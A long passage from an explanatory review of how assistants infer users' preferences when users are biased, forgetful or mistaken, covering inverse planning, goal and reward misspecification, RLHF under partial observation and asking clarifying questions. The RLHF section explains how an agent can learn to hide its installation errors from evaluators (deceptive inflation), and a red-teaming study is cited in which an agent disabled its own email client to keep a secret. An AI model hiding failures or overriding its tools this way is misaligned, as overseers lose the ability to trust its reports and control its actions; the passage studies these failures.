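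Evans and colleagues then checked whether people draw similar conclusions. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the person in the story knew all the facts, and saw two earlier outings that suggested a preference for the café. They then rated four explanations of each path, including a wish for variety and a fondness for long walks. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it.

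The second experiment removed the background information, and people wrote explanations in their own words, 31 for Alice's path and 40 for Beth's. The researchers sorted the explanations into four categories and matched each to a property of the model. One person wrote that Alice wanted a donut and didn't know about the nearer store. In the model, this means she puts the probability that the nearer store is open below 0.15. Another wrote that Beth was heading for the noodle shop and found it closed, which in the model means she had put the probability that it was open above 0.85. The other two categories were a preference for the second donut store over the first, and temptation. Few explanations fell outside the four.

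The model and the people agreed on the three highest-scoring properties for both paths. This is encouraging but not a demanding test, since there were only four properties and two random rankings would agree on the lowest a quarter of the time. They both also rated false beliefs and preferences above temptation, which had come first in the earlier experiment. Temptation scored lower in the model because it produces these paths only within a narrow range of utilities, such as the one from 17.5 to 40. People diagnosed the same path differently once they no longer knew what the person taking it knew or usually did, so an assistant's diagnoses will probably depend just as heavily on its history with the user.

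In a third experiment, 50 people saw someone choose the donut store twice and the café once, the second time by Beth's roundabout route. A learner that counts choices would infer a preference for donuts. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the participants agreed. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the participants may really have been evenly split. Agreement with people also doesn't prove that the model is right about the eater's preferences, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

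### What a wrong human model costs

To check whether an inference is right, a researcher needs to know what the person really wanted. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out that experimenters can't learn this from real people without relying on the assumptions they want to test. They therefore simulated people whose reward functions they had chosen.

A rational planner works out the value V of a situation s with the Bellman equation:

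V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r + γV(s′))

In words, the planner picks the action a with the highest total of the immediate reward r and the value of the next situation s′. It averages over the situations that might follow and applies the discount rate γ to later rewards. Chan and colleagues produced each bias by changing one part of this equation.

| Part of the equation | How they changed it | Resulting bias |
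|---|---|---|
| Taking the best action | Better actions are only more likely | Random error (Boltzmann rationality) |
| Probabilities of outcomes | More certain or more even than they really are | Illusion of control, or its opposite |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Good outcomes seem more or less likely than they are | Optimism or pessimism |
| Size of the reward | Large amounts shrink, and losses can count for more than gains | Loss aversion and insensitivity to scale |
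| Adding up rewards over time | Only the most intense moment counts | Neglect of duration |
| Discounting of later rewards | A lower γ, a limit on how many steps ahead the person looks, or hyperbolic discounting | Short-sightedness and temptation |

They ran these simulated people through 20 small random worlds, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. They compared a learner that knew the person's bias with one that made the standard assumption of rationality plus random error. The wrong assumption impaired learning far more than the biases themselves did. A learner that made it could even do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior, because it became confident in the wrong reward function. The misspecified flight assistant made the same kind of error when it grew almost certain that its user wanted sleep.

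The learner's model doesn't have to be exact. In many cases, a learner that had the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that made the standard assumption of random error. Even the wrong type of short-sightedness helped. When simulated people looked only a few steps ahead, a learner that thought they discounted the future steeply still beat the standard assumption. One of the paper's examples suggests why. A person walks to a small reward nearby and ignores a larger one further off. A learner that assumes the person saw both will conclude that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one. Any model in which distant rewards count for little avoids this mistake. A flight assistant could make the same mistake with a user who books the first acceptable fare on the page and never scrolls down to the cheaper ones.

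This result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem that no error in the discount rate is small enough to be safe. The theorem concerns the worst case over all reward functions, including some with enormous values, while Chan and colleagues averaged over a few dozen with modest values. An approximate model of bias can therefore help on average without being safe in every case.

They also found that biased people's preferences can be easier to infer than rational people's, provided the learner models the bias correctly. With enough data, for every bias except loss aversion, the learner inferred rewards better from a biased person than from a rational one at one or more strengths of the bias. Behaviour reveals preferences only if people with different preferences behave differently, and rational people may all behave the same. In one small world, for example, two rewards lie on either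 side of a dangerous hole. A rational person backs away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, while an optimist heads straight for the larger reward.

A driving simulation gave the same result. Chan and colleagues used four possible reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four, so the learner gained only 0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.386. A driver who planned three steps ahead sometimes swerved off the road to overtake, but only when they cared a great deal about speed. This gave the learner 0.696 units, about as much as ruling out two of the four reward functions. Chan and colleagues even suggest that people might learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. But the learner needs a precise model of a bias to exploit it in this way,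 whereas a rough model is often enough to avoid the worst errors.

### Following a user's memory as they act

The restaurant model works from a finished path, but an assistant usually has to decide while the user is still acting. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) developed a way to do this for users who forget. In their everyday example, a person looks for a misplaced phone in several unlikely places. The search may be a sensible response to a faulty memory of where the phone was, even though it looks irrational.

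The idea has been tested in a T-shaped maze. A simulated user starts in a corridor, looks at an object in a room at the bottom, and must then go to the arm at the top that contains a matching object. At every step, each memory of the object has a probability θ of going blank. The user works out what to believe from the remaining memories and acts sensibly on that belief. At θ = 0, the user looks once and goes to the correct arm. At 0.4, the user looks for longer to build up more memories, and at 0.7, the user forgets on the way and goes back to check. At 1, the user picks an arm at random without looking.

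The assistant sees the maze and the user's moves, and has to infer both θ and what the user currently remembers. It keeps a set of guesses about θ and, for each one, a set of guesses about what the user remembers. After every move, it simulates the forgetting for each guess, works out what the user would then believe, and checks how probable the move was given that belief. It then shifts weight toward the guesses that made the move more probable. This technique, nested particle filtering, replaces an exact calculation that would grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps.

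The average error in the estimate of θ fell by 90 per cent by step 45 and reached about 0.009, on a scale from 0 to 1, by step 100. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the assistant took a while to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6 because users with either value often make the same moves.

Zhu and colleagues then let an assistant choose between doing nothing, reminding the user of something they had seen, and telling them what to do. Reminders carried a small penalty and instructions a larger one. The assistant learned to leave users with θ up to 0.3 mostly alone. Between 0.4 and 0.8, it gave many more hints, including reminders just before the user had to choose an arm. From 0.9 upwards, it relied more on instructions, because the user would forget a reminder almost at once. A travel assistant that worked this way might say nothing to a user who remembers the early train, mention it to one who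 sometimes forgets, and suggest the 06:10 flight to one who always forgets.

The result depends on generous assumptions. The simulated users forget exactly as the assistant's model describes, and they always trust the assistant's reminders. The assistant also knows the user's goal, so it estimates how bad the user's memory is but never has to decide whether a strange move comes from forgetting or from an unusual goal.

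### Adding what the user says

A user's words can also narrow down what their actions leave open. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) combines words and actions in a puzzle where a person and a robot collect keys to open doors and reach one of four gems. In one case, the person asks for a red key when there are three within reach. Their moves so far make sense only if they want the yellow gem, and only one of the red keys helps them get it, so the robot fetches that key.

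The robot assumes that the person has a plan for both of them and that any request summarises part of it. For each possible gem, it multiplies the gem's prior probability by the probability of the person's moves under the plan and by the probability that someone with that plan would say what the person said. A language model supplies only the last probability. The robot also has to avoid treating its own behaviour as evidence. If it took its own standing still to be part of the person's plan, it would conclude that the person wanted something that needed no help.

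In 30 such puzzles, the method gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 for words alone and 0.31 for moves alone. People who judged the same puzzles averaged 0.67. No method could reach 1, because some puzzles fit more than one gem. In a simulated household with a larger range of tasks, the averages were 0.63 for words and actions combined, 0.37 for words alone and 0.25 for actions alone. The model assumes that the person knows where everything is, so it can identify the goal behind a vague request but can't detect when a request rests on a false belief. The restaurant model's treatment of beliefs could in principle fix this.

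### Inferring values from other values

Even a perfect reading of everything a user says and does leaves out most of what they care about. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem. He doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had a reason to show it. Statistics can fill some gaps, as when Spotify predicts which unfamiliar bands a listener will like, but they need precedents, which don't exist for a new technology or an unfamiliar disaster.

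He argues that a learner can work out many missing values from those it already knows, because people want most things for the sake of other things. Someone who observes that Miriam gets a flu vaccination can infer that she wants to be vaccinated, and from this that she wants to avoid flu. The inference also runs the other way, from her dislike of flu and her belief that vaccines work to her wish for the vaccine. In his formula, the value of an outcome o is

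V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is what the outcome is worth in itself, and Impact(o, x) is how much the person thinks it improves their prospects regarding some other outcome x. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that the vaccine lowers her risk from 20 per cent to 5. Her expected loss falls from 20 to 5, so being vaccinated is worth 15 to her. If she thought the vaccine didn't work, it would be worth nothing, even though she dislikes flu just as much.

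A model of the user's beliefs and biases helps tell the causes apart because it records why the user wants something. A conventional utility function can record that the user ranks late flights above early ones, but not that they do so only to be sure of reaching the airport. An assistant that stored the reason could drop the preference once the user learned of a train to the airport, and could avoid assuming that the user also dislikes breakfast meetings.

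One objection is that r(o) can absorb any failure of the theory. Suppose Miriam dreads flu, believes the vaccine works and still doesn't want it. She may hate needles, which would make r(o) negative, or she may never have connected the two thoughts. The formula fits both explanations, so an assistant that relies on it still can't tell a taste from a mistake. De Font-Reaulx can answer that people predict each other's values well anyway, and he is surely right that a stranger wouldn't want the scorpion either. But in the scorpion case, health and safety outweigh almost anything else a person might feel about the outcome. In a choice between two flights, r(o) may be as large as everything the assistant can derive.

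### Where hand-built models run out

All these models can find only the causes their designers included. In an example from *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), Alice and Bob share several dishes. A standard inverse-planning model infers that each of them wanted to try several things and that sharing was an efficient way to do it. It leaves out the possibility that sharing had to do with their relationship. The paper adds relationships to the model as a factor that changes how much of a burden it is for two people to act together. A flight assistant whose model left out relationships would misread a user who cancelled the 06:10 flight to travel with a colleague. Chan and colleagues accept that people show a mixture of biases, including some that nobody has discovered yet.

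The worlds in which researchers have tested the models are also small. They consist of a few restaurants on a grid, a maze with two arms, or four gems behind coloured doors. In most of them, the learner knows exactly what each action leads to. The driving and household simulations are richer, but still much simpler than a user's inbox.

Larger worlds take a lot of computation because the learner has to solve the person's planning problem again for every combination of wants, beliefs and biases. Evans and colleagues divided each unknown into a limited number of values and checked every combination. Ten values for each of five unknowns make 100,000 combinations, and a sixth unknown makes it a million. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also checked every possibility, and say that this stops working as the number of goals and plans grows. Zhu and colleagues had to train a separate policy in advance for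 each of 11 memory levels, so a second bias with 11 levels would bring the total to 121. Approximations can reduce the computation. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) represents a person's belief as separate probabilities for the location of each object. For ten objects and ten places, this takes 100 numbers instead of ten billion, though it can't express a belief that two objects are in the same place when the person doesn't know which place.

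When there is little evidence, the conclusion depends heavily on the priors. Evans and colleagues gave every value of each unknown the same prior within fixed limits, which is itself a choice. When they made very erratic behaviour less probable from the start, the model's confidence that the person who ate more donuts preferred the café rose above 0.59. In the flight example, the assistant began with a probability of 0.30 that the user thought there was no train, and the cancellation and the taxi raised it to about 0.65. If it had begun at 0.10, perhaps because most of its other users know the timetable, the same two observations would have raised it only to 0.32, and the assistant would have concluded that this user probably knew about the train too.

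## What if the user is mistaken about the assistant?

The models so far cover false beliefs about trains, noodle shops and the location of a lost phone, but a user can also be wrong about the assistant. Suppose a user asks for a cheap flight on Tuesday and doesn't mention a ten o'clock meeting because they assume the assistant can see their calendar. It can't, so it books a flight that lands at noon. Or suppose the user misreads the confirmation of a good flight, as in the original example, and gives the booking a bad rating. The first mistake distorts the user's instructions and the second distorts their feedback, so an assistant that takes either at face value will learn the wrong thing about what the user wants.

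### Instructions based on a wrong picture

Mechergui and Sreedharan study distorted instructions under the name of human-aware goal alignment. In their example, the owner of a household robot asks it for a cup of tea. The nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard, and a robot that took the quickest route would use them. The owner wants the good leaves but hasn't said so. The owner has also given the robot a plan, which is to fetch the ladder, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The robot can't follow the plan because it can't climb ladders, but the plan is still evidence of what the owner wants.

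The formal version has four parts. A goal here is a list of facts that must be true at the end.

| Part | In the tea example |
|---|---|
| The robot's true model, which gives what each action requires and changes | The robot can't climb |
| The user's model of the robot | The robot can climb |
| The stated goal | There is tea |
| The true goal, which contains the stated goal and whatever the user left out | There is tea, made with good leaves |

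A stated goal is misaligned if the real robot could achieve everything in it without achieving everything in the true goal, for example by making tea with the poor leaves. This definition covers both an owner who forgot to mention the leaves and one who never imagined that the robot would use the poor ones. By this standard, most everyday requests are probably misaligned, since people leave out whatever seems obvious.

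To find the true goal, the robot runs the user's plan in the user's model and lists every fact that would then be true. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the plan would give the user everything they want if the robot were as the user imagines. So the true goal must include the stated goal and contain only facts on the list. If the robot can make the whole list true in some other way, it does so without asking the user anything. Here it can't, because the list includes the fact that the robot used the ladder.

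Asking "Is that all you want?" wouldn't help much. The owner can't imagine tea made without water, so they would never think to mention water. The robot instead asks about one fact at a time, and it estimates how likely each fact f is to belong to the true goal:

P(f is in the goal) ∝ e^(−β × |C − C_f|)

C is the number of steps in the user's plan. C_f is the number of steps in the shortest plan that, in the user's model, achieves both the stated goal and f. β measures how reliably the user plans, as α did in the softmax formula. Suppose the user's plan has six steps, while using the tea at the bottom of the cupboard would take three. Good leaves need all six steps, so with β = 1 they get a weight of 1. Water gets only e^(−3), or about 0.05, because the three-step plan would also have included it. The user surely wants water, so the low weight means only that the extra steps aren't evidence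 of that. The reasoning resembles the inference from Beth's roundabout walk, except that here the plans are compared within the user's model of the robot.

The robot ranks its questions by this estimate and by how much the answer would help determine whether it can meet the goal. It gives up if the owner insists on something impossible. It stops asking once it finds a plan that achieves the stated goal, everything the owner has confirmed and everything it hasn't yet asked about. If the owner says they don't care about the ladder, the robot can look for another way to get the good leaves.

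Over ten runs of this example, the robot asked 4.2 questions on average and eight at most. A human helper would probably ask none, because most people want good tea and don't care whether anyone used a ladder. The method models what the owner believes about the robot, but has no general knowledge of what people want for its own sake and what they accept as a means.

Mechergui and Sreedharan also tried the method on 25 standard planning problems. They deleted one fact from each goal to get the stated goal, and deleted some requirements and side effects of actions to get the user's model, so the simulated user thought the robot's job was easier than it was. In 13 problems, the robot asked nothing, because it could achieve everything on the user's list. In eight of the other 12, it asked about more than four fifths of the facts it could have asked about, so most of the reduction in questions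 came from the 13 problems where it asked none.

### When the user specifies rewards

Mechergui and Sreedharan later extended the approach from goals to reward functions in *Expectation Alignment* (2024). They assume that a user starts with expectations, for example that the robot will reach the kitchen and never enter a puddle. The user then chooses a reward function they believe will make the robot meet these expectations. The reward function is misspecified if some policy that is optimal for the real robot violates at least one expectation.

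Sometimes no reward function can both seem right to the user and produce the outcome they want. For example, a robot might have to press one of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, when its supervisor has mixed them up. Rewards are for actions, and the robot can't act after reaching an end state, so the supervisor can only give a higher reward for pressing one switch than for pressing the other. Any reward function they would accept favours the switch they think is safe, which actually sends the robot to the unsafe state. They would think a reward function that worked was wrong. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it makes no sense to search for one true reward function in such cases. But the expectation that the robot will end up safe applies whichever switch is the safe one.

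The example depends on the rule that the supervisor can reward only actions. If the supervisor could reward the robot for arriving in the safe state, the same reward function would work in both models, and the robot would press the correct switch. So the example supports a narrower conclusion, that when a user has specified the means, an assistant should look for the outcome the user had in mind.

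To work out what the user might expect, the robot calculates which policies the user thinks are optimal under the stated reward function. A place that one of these policies visits can't be forbidden, or the user would have chosen a different reward function, and likewise a place that one of them skips can't be a required destination. This leaves two lists, one of places the user might want the robot to avoid and one of places they might want it to visit. The robot looks for a policy that respects both lists and, if there isn't one, asks about the places causing the conflict.

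In grid worlds of up to 144 squares, the robot needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The new method broke no expectations, but the experiment gave it the right model of the user and correct answers, which together guarantee that result. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as a clue to a single true reward, broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. It couldn't ask questions, so the comparison partly measures the value of asking.

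### Feedback from someone who saw only part of the work

Distorted feedback matters most in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots. Human evaluators compare pairs of outputs, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and the developer trains the model to score well on it. The standard theory assumes the evaluators see everything the model did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when the evaluators see only part of it.

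They assume that an evaluator forms beliefs about what happened from what they saw, then makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on how good they believe each outcome was. Training then favours the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator. Behaviour can look better than it is, which Lang and colleagues call overestimation, or worse than it is, which they call underestimation. They compare the behaviour that looks best with the behaviour that really is best and define two ways for training to go wrong:

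- **Deceptive inflation:** the evaluator overestimates the agent's behaviour more than they would the best behaviour, and it looks better to them.
- **Overjustification:** the evaluator underestimates the agent's behaviour less than they would the best behaviour, but it is really worse. The agent has paid too much to make its work visible.

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that behaviour that looks best to the evaluator but isn't must show at least one of these failures, provided that what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened and not on chance.

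In the main example, an agent installs drivers for a graphics card and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. Suppose the drivers are worth 1 and CUDA another 10. A failed installation subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent suppresses the error message. The evaluator sees only a log. If the log shows the drivers but not CUDA, either the agent stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1, or it tried CUDA and hid the failure, for a total of −5. An evaluator who puts the probability of a hidden failure at 0.5 will value this log at −2.

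The table shows the average worth of each behaviour and how it looks to the evaluator. In the easy case, CUDA installs successfully with probability 0.5, and the evaluator suspects a hidden failure with probability 0.5. In the hard case, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9.

| What the agent does | Easy case, real worth | Easy case, apparent worth | Hard case, real worth | Hard case, apparent worth |
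|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the easy case, the agent should log its errors, but it learns in training to hide them. Half the time, CUDA works and the evaluator sees a successful log, worth 11. The other half of the time, the log is ambiguous, and the evaluator values it at −2 instead of the −4 an honest error message would have received. Hiding errors to get a higher rating is called deceptive inflation. With these rewards, it disappears if the evaluator's suspicion of ambiguous logs rises above 5/6.

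An evaluator can also be too suspicious. In the hard case, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, because installing CUDA will probably fail. But the evaluator is so suspicious of a log that doesn't mention CUDA that it rates an honest decision to stop below an honest failure. Training therefore teaches the agent to try the installation anyway and show the result, which is overjustification.

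Both failures come from a mistake about how the agent behaves. An ideal evaluator who knew that the agent always hid its errors would infer a failure from a missing message. They would correctly value hiding at 3 in the easy case and prefer honest logs.

### What remains unclear when the learner knows the user's belief

A learner could try to correct for the evaluator's limited view. If it knows how likely the evaluator thinks each explanation of a log is, it can look for a reward function that would lead someone with those beliefs to make the observed choices. Lang and colleagues show that this method determines the value of each course of events up to an added constant and what they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity consists of any changes to these values that, for every log, average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs.

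The easy case has such an ambiguity, because the log of a successful CUDA installation is the same whether or not the agent had set errors to be hidden. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely. Both outcomes are really worth 11, but if one were worth 21 and the other 1, the average would still be 11 and the evaluator would make the same choices. A learner that gave 21 to a success with errors hidden would value hiding at 8 and logging at −1.5. So the agent might still learn to hide its errors, even though the learner has a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs.

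Lang and colleagues tested this correction with a simulated evaluator on the two CUDA cases and two cases with another package. Standard training produced the wrong behaviour in all four. Training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account produced the right behaviour in three, failing only in the easy CUDA case. They attribute its success in the hard CUDA case to luck, because their theory predicts an ambiguity there too.

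They prove that, without ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the learner's model of the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred worths. This is more reassuring than Skalse and Abate's result about the discount rate. But the error still depends on how close the situation is to ambiguity, so the inference is fragile when the evaluator can barely tell two outcomes apart.

### Belief models made of features

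Nobody holds a probability for every possible sequence of events on a computer. People think in broader terms, such as whether the installation worked. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Leon Lang and Patrick Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features. If ξ is what really happened, o is what the person saw, and R(ω) is how much the person values feature ω, then

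real worth of ξ = Σ λ(ξ, ω) × R(ω)

judged worth of o = Σ ε(o, ω) × R(ω)

Here λ is how strongly a feature is really present, and ε is how strongly the person believes it is. A human belief model consists of λ, ε and the list of features. The learner is given this model and has to infer R from the person's judgements.

Suppose a user misreads a flight confirmation and thinks the direct 06:10 flight has two stops. They value each stop at −20 and an early start at −10, so they rate the flight −50. An assistant that assumes the user knows the flight is direct will conclude that they value an early start at −50. An assistant that knows what the user believes learns only that two stops and an early start add up to −50. If the user also rates a later flight with one stop at −20, this assistant can work out both values and see that the real 06:10 flight is worth −10 to the user. A judgement based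 on a false belief can therefore be as informative as one based on a true belief, provided the assistant knows what the belief was.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the judgements determine the worth of everything that could happen. This holds if every combination of features that could occur is a weighted sum of combinations the person has believed in. In the example, "direct and early" equals "two stops and early" minus twice "one stop". Without the later flight, the assistant couldn't tell whether the user disliked stops, early starts or both.

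In practice, nobody knows the exact list of features a person uses. Lang and Forré show that the learner can use a different list if its model covers the true model, meaning that it can represent every combination of worths and judgements that the true model allows. If a covering model is also complete, the learner can use it in place of the true model and infer the same worths.

Suppose the user cares about only one feature, hassle, and values it at −10 per unit. Each stop adds two units of hassle, and an early start adds one. The assistant's model contains stops and early starts but not hassle. It still covers the user's model, because hassle is a weighted sum of the two, both in reality and in what the user believes. If early starts bothered the user only on trips with a stop, no weighted sum of the two would capture this, and the assistant would need another feature. A longer list of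 features makes it easier to cover the user's model, but it adds unknown values, so the assistant will usually need more varied judgements to make the model complete.

Lang and Forré propose building a covering model from a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data. Researchers already use sparse autoencoders to translate a language model's internal activity into features that people can understand, and this translation is linear (it uses weighted sums). If a person's features can be recovered in the same way, the foundation model's internal features could be used in their place. The foundation model would need adapting to represent what the person would believe after seeing the log, including their mistakes, and not just what really happened. Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary, and their paper contains no experiments.

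### Where the assistant would get the belief model

Real evaluators make such mistakes. Lang and Forré cite an early case in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and praised it for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. They also cite evidence that language models can mislead people who lack the time or skill to check the models' work. But none of the four papers tested its solution on real people. The CUDA experiments used a simulated evaluator, and Mechergui and Sreedharan's tests used simulated users.

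The solutions also assume that the assistant already has a model of what the user believes about it. Mechergui and Sreedharan cite other research on learning such models, but learning a person's beliefs and values from the same behaviour raises the problem of planners and rewards again.

Unlike with the train, the assistant has a record of what it did and what it showed the user, so it can see where the two differ. It can then notice that the user might be mistaken, but it can't tell whether they are. In the CUDA example, an evaluator's judgement of the log depends on how suspicious they are, which isn't recorded in the log. The assistant needs at least a rough model of how people interpret what they see, though for a flight confirmation this could just be a list of details that people often misread.

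The assistant could also try to correct the user's mistake directly. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many quick evaluations based on a partial view with a few time-consuming ones based on a full view, or letting people question the AI about what matters to them. People's time limits the first option, since a real log may run to thousands of lines. The second requires a way to check that the AI's answers match its internal representations, which they describe as an unsolved problem. A flight booking is much easier to show in full, and a confirmation with "direct flight" in large letters might prevent the bad rating without any model of this particular user.

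## How far can an assistant get by spotting misfits and asking questions?

A waiter who brings the wrong dish sees that something is wrong, asks what the customer ordered and fetches it, without working out the customer's beliefs and biases. An assistant might manage in much the same way, mainly by noticing when a user's behaviour doesn't fit what it has learned and asking the user to explain. This could work because the user is available to answer questions and usually knows more about their own plans than any model captures.

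### Noticing that nothing fits

An assistant that considers only fares and sleep can explain why a user would swap a 06:10 flight for a later one that costs 50 euros more. It can't explain why a user would cancel the 06:10 flight and book one that leaves at 05:40 and costs 140 euros more, since that flight is both earlier and more expensive. A standard learner would still pick the explanation that fits best, however poorly, and adjust its estimates. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues built a robot that learns less when none of its explanations fits well.

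Their robot arm carries a cup to a table while a person pushes the arm to correct its route. The robot has a list of features the person might care about, such as the cup's distance from the table, and represents the person's goal as a set of weights θ on those features. Its human model is the Boltzmann rule again:

P(u | θ, β) ∝ e^(−β × C(u, θ))

Here u is the push, and C is the cost of the effort and the resulting movement under the weights θ. Like α in earlier formulas, β measures how reliably the person's pushes suit their goal. Designers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues let the robot estimate it. If the person looks erratic under every goal on the list, the estimate is low, and the robot treats a low estimate as low confidence in its own understanding.

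To estimate β from a single push, the robot compares the effort the person used with the least effort that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ × (effort used − least effort needed))

Effort is the squared strength of the push, k is the number of separate forces that make up the push, and λ measures how much people mind the effort. Suppose k / 2λ is 10 and the person uses 10 units of effort. If they push the cup straight down towards the table, 9 units might have been enough, which gives β = 10. If they instead turn a tilted cup upright, and the robot models only distance from the table, the cup may drop slightly as a side effect. One unit would have been enough to lower it that far, so β is only about 1.1.

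The robot analysed earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew, and learned from them which values of β to expect. It now multiplies its usual adjustment by a number between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 when it can explain the correction and close to 0 when it can't. Earlier methods always made the full adjustment.

Twelve people tested the robot in four tasks. In two of them it carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature on its list in one task of each pair. When the feature was missing, the cautious robot's movements ended up closer to the desired ones than those of a robot with a fixed β (p = 0.001; chance alone would produce so large a difference about once in a thousand experiments). When the feature was on the list, the two robots performed about equally well, so caution didn't measurably worsen performance.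 Participants noticed less unwanted learning with the cautious robot, but it still didn't know what they wanted, and they didn't rate it as better at finishing the task or at understanding them.

The best argument for spotting misfits is that an assistant can avoid a false conclusion without knowing what caused the misfit. After the 05:40 booking, a cautious assistant would leave its estimates for money and sleep almost unchanged. That is the right response whether the user misread the departure time or wants to travel with a colleague.

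### What low confidence leaves open

The right repair still depends on the cause of the low confidence, which low confidence alone doesn't reveal. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a goal missing from the robot's list from a wrong model of how people act. Two of their other tests, in which people guided the arm through the whole movement, show why. In one, 12 people kept the cup away from their own bodies, a goal that was not on the list. The robot correctly had low confidence in every goal.

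In the other test, people kept the cup close to the table, a goal that was on the robot's list. The robot's formula added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole route, so the ideal demonstration would lower the cup at once and then slide it along just above the table. Most people lowered it gradually. Measured against that ideal, their movements looked erratic, and a single demonstration gave the robot only weak evidence for the right goal, although all 12 together were enough. The list was adequate here, but the robot's assumption about how people pursue the goal was wrong.

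Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence could stop and ask, or could ignore the correction. Ignoring the correction protects what the robot has already learned, but a person who wants something the robot has no concept of could keep pushing the robot without effect.

Some wrong explanations also fit the behaviour well. From a different starting position, some of the routes that kept the cup away from people's bodies also avoided a laptop. Protecting the laptop was on the robot's list of goals, so the robot became confident that this was what these people wanted. Likewise, the flight assistant whose list leaves out false beliefs would detect no misfit when a user is wrong about the trains. Bobu and colleagues expect longer lists of goals to make such errors harder to catch, since some goal on the list will explain almost any single correction. The robot would then need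 many varied corrections to discover that no goal explains them all.

Assistants built on language models may also fail to notice their own limits. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers tried over two weeks to break agents that had email accounts and control of their own computers. The agents could carry out well-defined tasks, but Shapira and colleagues judged that the agents couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner. One agent disabled its own email client to try to keep a secret. The researchers were looking for failures, so the study doesn't show how common they are in ordinary use.

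### Showing the user alternatives

An assistant can ask for help more usefully if it first works out what would have changed its own behaviour. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that has learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs but crashes when it tries to fetch a glass one. The user can't tell whether the problem was the mug, its location or the coffee table. The robot asks for one demonstration of the right behaviour, then searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have led it to act as demonstrated. It finds that it would have succeeded with a ceramic mug, and shows the user this alternative, called a counterfactual.

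The user then says whether the material should matter. If it shouldn't, the robot makes copies of the demonstration with mugs of other materials and trains on them. If the user considers the glass object a cup, not a mug, the material matters, and the robot doesn't train itself to ignore it. The robot never has to work out what the user is thinking, because its search concerns only its own behaviour and the user tells it the preference.

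Peng and colleagues tested this with 20 people, who each judged 12 failures in three simulated environments. Participants said which feature of the scene had caused the failure and whether it should matter for the task. They identified the cause significantly more accurately when they saw a counterfactual than when they saw only the failed behaviour. The gain was largest for a robot arm that handled objects in 29 shapes and 81 colours. When the feature mattered, participants correctly said so 79 per cent of the time. The more accurate feedback made the robots' further training more efficient.

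The 79 per cent is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. The researchers told participants the goal, such as going to the blue object, so participants applied an instruction rather than consulting their own tastes. A program also supplied the demonstrations that real users would have to give.

A pilot study with five people suggests why the counterfactuals helped. Without them, nobody did better than chance at naming the features that mattered. Two people included too many because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. The other three left some out because they didn't imagine how the scene might change. For example, when the task was to put an object on a blue pan, they chose the colour but forgot that the robot might also see blue things that weren't pans. The sample is tiny, but the result fits everyday experience. "Would you have kept the 06:10 flight if a train got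 you there in time?" is easier to answer than "What matters to you in a flight?"

### What a question is worth

Questions take time and can annoy the user, so an assistant has to decide when one is worth asking. Suppose its best guess about the cause is right with probability 0.4, as in the first flight calculation. A wrong repair costs 5 and a question costs 1. If the assistant acts at once, it loses 0.6 × 5 = 3 on average. If it asks first, and acting on the answer is right with probability q, it loses

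1 + 5 × (1 − q)

This is less than 3 only if q is above 0.6. At q = 0.9 the average loss falls to 1.5, but at q = 0.5 it rises to 3.5, and the assistant would have done better to guess. In general, if the best guess is right with probability p, a wrong repair costs L and a question costs c, asking pays when

q − p > c / L

Here the question is worth asking only if it makes the right repair at least 20 percentage points more likely. If the best guess is already right more than 80% of the time, even a perfect answer isn't worth the interruption. If the user can undo a wrong booking for free, so that the penalty for a mistake is only 2, the question must raise the chance of the right repair by at least 50 percentage points.

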